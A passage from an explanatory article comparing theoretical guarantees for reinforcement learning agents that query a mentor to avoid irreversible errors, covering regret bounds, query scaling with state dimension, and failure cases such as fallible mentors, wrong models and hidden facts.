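Ignoring constants and logarithms, both the regret and the number of questions grow like k. Since (2n+1)/(2n+2) is below 1, the share of steps with a question approaches zero, at a rate that depends heavily on n. The last row of the table uses the 192 numbers into which LeWorldModel compresses an image.

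| Numbers per state (n) | Questions in a million steps | Share of steps | Steps before the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 530,000 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 192 | 965,000 | 96% | 10⁷⁷² |

At one step per second, 10⁸ steps take about three years and 10¹² take about 32,000 years. The agent makes its k random checks even in familiar states, so with these settings it asks at least this often on average, and the figures are not just pessimistic upper limits.

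The regret limit becomes useless even sooner. With the same 5 errors and L = 1, the calculation above gives a limit of about 2.7 million in ten dimensions, but an agent can lose at most a million in a million steps. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about a ten-dimensional robot's reward over a million steps, even though the robot asks for help at every other step.

The agent needs so many examples mainly because it has to cover a space with many dimensions, not because some errors are irreversible. Plaut and colleagues point out that Ortner and Ryabko obtained a regret limit with the same exponent in 2012 for infinite state spaces where the agent can recover from every error. An initial set of recorded examples could make many of the agent's questions unnecessary, but the present theorem assumes that the agent starts with none. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for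 practical use, partly because one of its steps takes too much computation. The theorem is valuable because it proves that an agent can become self-sufficient in a world with irreversible errors.

### What other guarantees ask of the teacher

Methods from two 2019 papers need far fewer requests, but both assume a finite number of states. An agent in a finite world can eventually ask about every state, and it will meet many of them again.

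*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) lets the agent hand over single actions to an advisor. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the advisor behaves. It picks one at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. If the advisor would never take the agent's next action under even one remaining hypothesis, that action may be a trap, so the agent lets the advisor act instead.

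On the small driving map, suppose the agent wants to take the short road but still considers it possible that the advisor never would. It lets the advisor decide. If the advisor takes the short road, the agent drops that hypothesis. If the advisor takes the long road, the hypothesis becomes more likely.

The advisor has to be "sane", meaning that it never takes an action that lowers the best reward attainable in the long run, and that it has at least some small probability of taking the best action. If every action carries a risk, taking the least dangerous one still counts as sane. The advisor may otherwise be clumsy, and where no action does lasting damage, even an advisor that acts at random qualifies. The agent learns to come close to the best possible policy, while the theorem by Plaut and colleagues only guarantees that the agent will match the mentor.

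For a discount factor of 0.999999, which corresponds to planning about a million steps ahead, the number of requests in Kosoy's bound scales as (1/0.000001)^(1/4), or about 32. Plaut and colleagues' agent needs about 32,000 in one dimension. But the constants in Kosoy's bound are large. The number of requests also grows roughly with the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, so 100 hypotheses multiply it by about 1,000, which removes the advantage, and a realistic robot would need many more hypotheses than that.

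In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, Maillard and colleagues (2019) study a learner that asks for a different kind of help. It specifies a policy and requests a roll-out, a record of what happens when someone follows that policy. The teacher needs a way to try the policy without stranding the learner, such as an accurate simulator or a second car, but doesn't have to know the right action. In a large class of problems, the regret grows like √T and the number of steps in these roll-outs grows like log T. For a million steps, √T is 1,000 and log T is about 14, ignoring constants. However, Plaut, Zhu and Russell point out that both limits depend on how bad an irreversible action can be, and in the worst case both grow in proportion to T.

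| Method | Worlds it covers | What the teacher must do | How requests grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Any computable world | Act in the agent's place without causing disaster | The rate falls to zero, at no stated speed |
| Kosoy | A finite list of finite worlds | Avoid all lasting damage, sometimes take the best action | (1/(1 − γ))^(1/4) |
| Maillard and colleagues | Many finite worlds | Carry out a policy that the learner specifies | log T |
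| Plaut and colleagues | Infinitely many states that satisfy local generalization | Show its own action in the present state | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |

In three of these methods, the teacher shows or takes an action and, unlike the teacher in REX-D, doesn't have to judge the agent's plans. Cohen and colleagues consider this an advantage in complex situations. A mentor may never carry out a dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, but might not recognise the danger if an agent proposed it.

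### When an assumption fails

**A fallible mentor.** The theorems that compare the agent with its mentor still hold if the mentor consistently takes a 1% risk, and the agent learns to take about the same risk. Occasional mistakes are more damaging, because the theorems assume that the mentor follows a fixed policy. Plaut and colleagues' agent would store the wrong answer as an example and never remove it, so it would treat the action as familiar in nearby states. Similarly, a wrong confirmation in REX-D permanently raises the acceptable risk. Plaut and colleagues' agent has some protection, because it still takes the action only if its learner also proposes it.

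If the advisor takes a fatal action even once, Kosoy's agent drops every hypothesis in which that action is fatal, including the true one. By then the agent is already in the trap, because the advisor's action takes effect in the real world.

**A wrong model.** Kosoy's theorem holds only if the agent's hypotheses include the true world, and Mentee must also start with the mentor's true policy among those it considers possible. Plaut and colleagues' agent doesn't estimate how the world works, so it doesn't need a correct transition model, but it does need a good measure of the distance between states. If the state description omits whether the car carries a spare, two very different situations are at distance zero, and the agent won't ask for help. Chowdhury and colleagues proved that even a model that predicts the average outcome perfectly can be insufficient, using two worlds that differ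 only in whether crossings end in a fall.

*Hidden facts.* The plate with a spoon hidden underneath causes the same difficulty because it looks just like one on which the teacher once safely placed a cup. The theorems of Kosoy and of Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent observes the full state. Mentee's beliefs depend on everything it has observed, and its possible worlds may contain hidden facts, so its guarantee doesn't need this assumption. It is the only one of the four with a proof for such worlds, but a real program can only approximate its calculations because they range over all computable worlds.

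The distance rule was made for dangers unlike anything the agent has met, and it works if the new situation also looks new. A vehicle that meets snow for the first time should find no similar example and ask the mentor. REX-D would check only for dangers already in its library. But the distance rule requires perfect distances, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and nobody has yet built one. Black ice, for example, may look almost the same as a wet road. The mentor also has to know what to do on snow and answer before the vehicle has to act.

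None of the results here cover an agent that starts without prior knowledge and has no teacher. Plaut and colleagues suggest that such an agent might learn from bad experiences that fall short of catastrophe, as someone becomes more careful about food after surviving serious food poisoning. This requires some warning before the catastrophe, and there is none if a peg rolls off the table the first time the robot grasps it badly.
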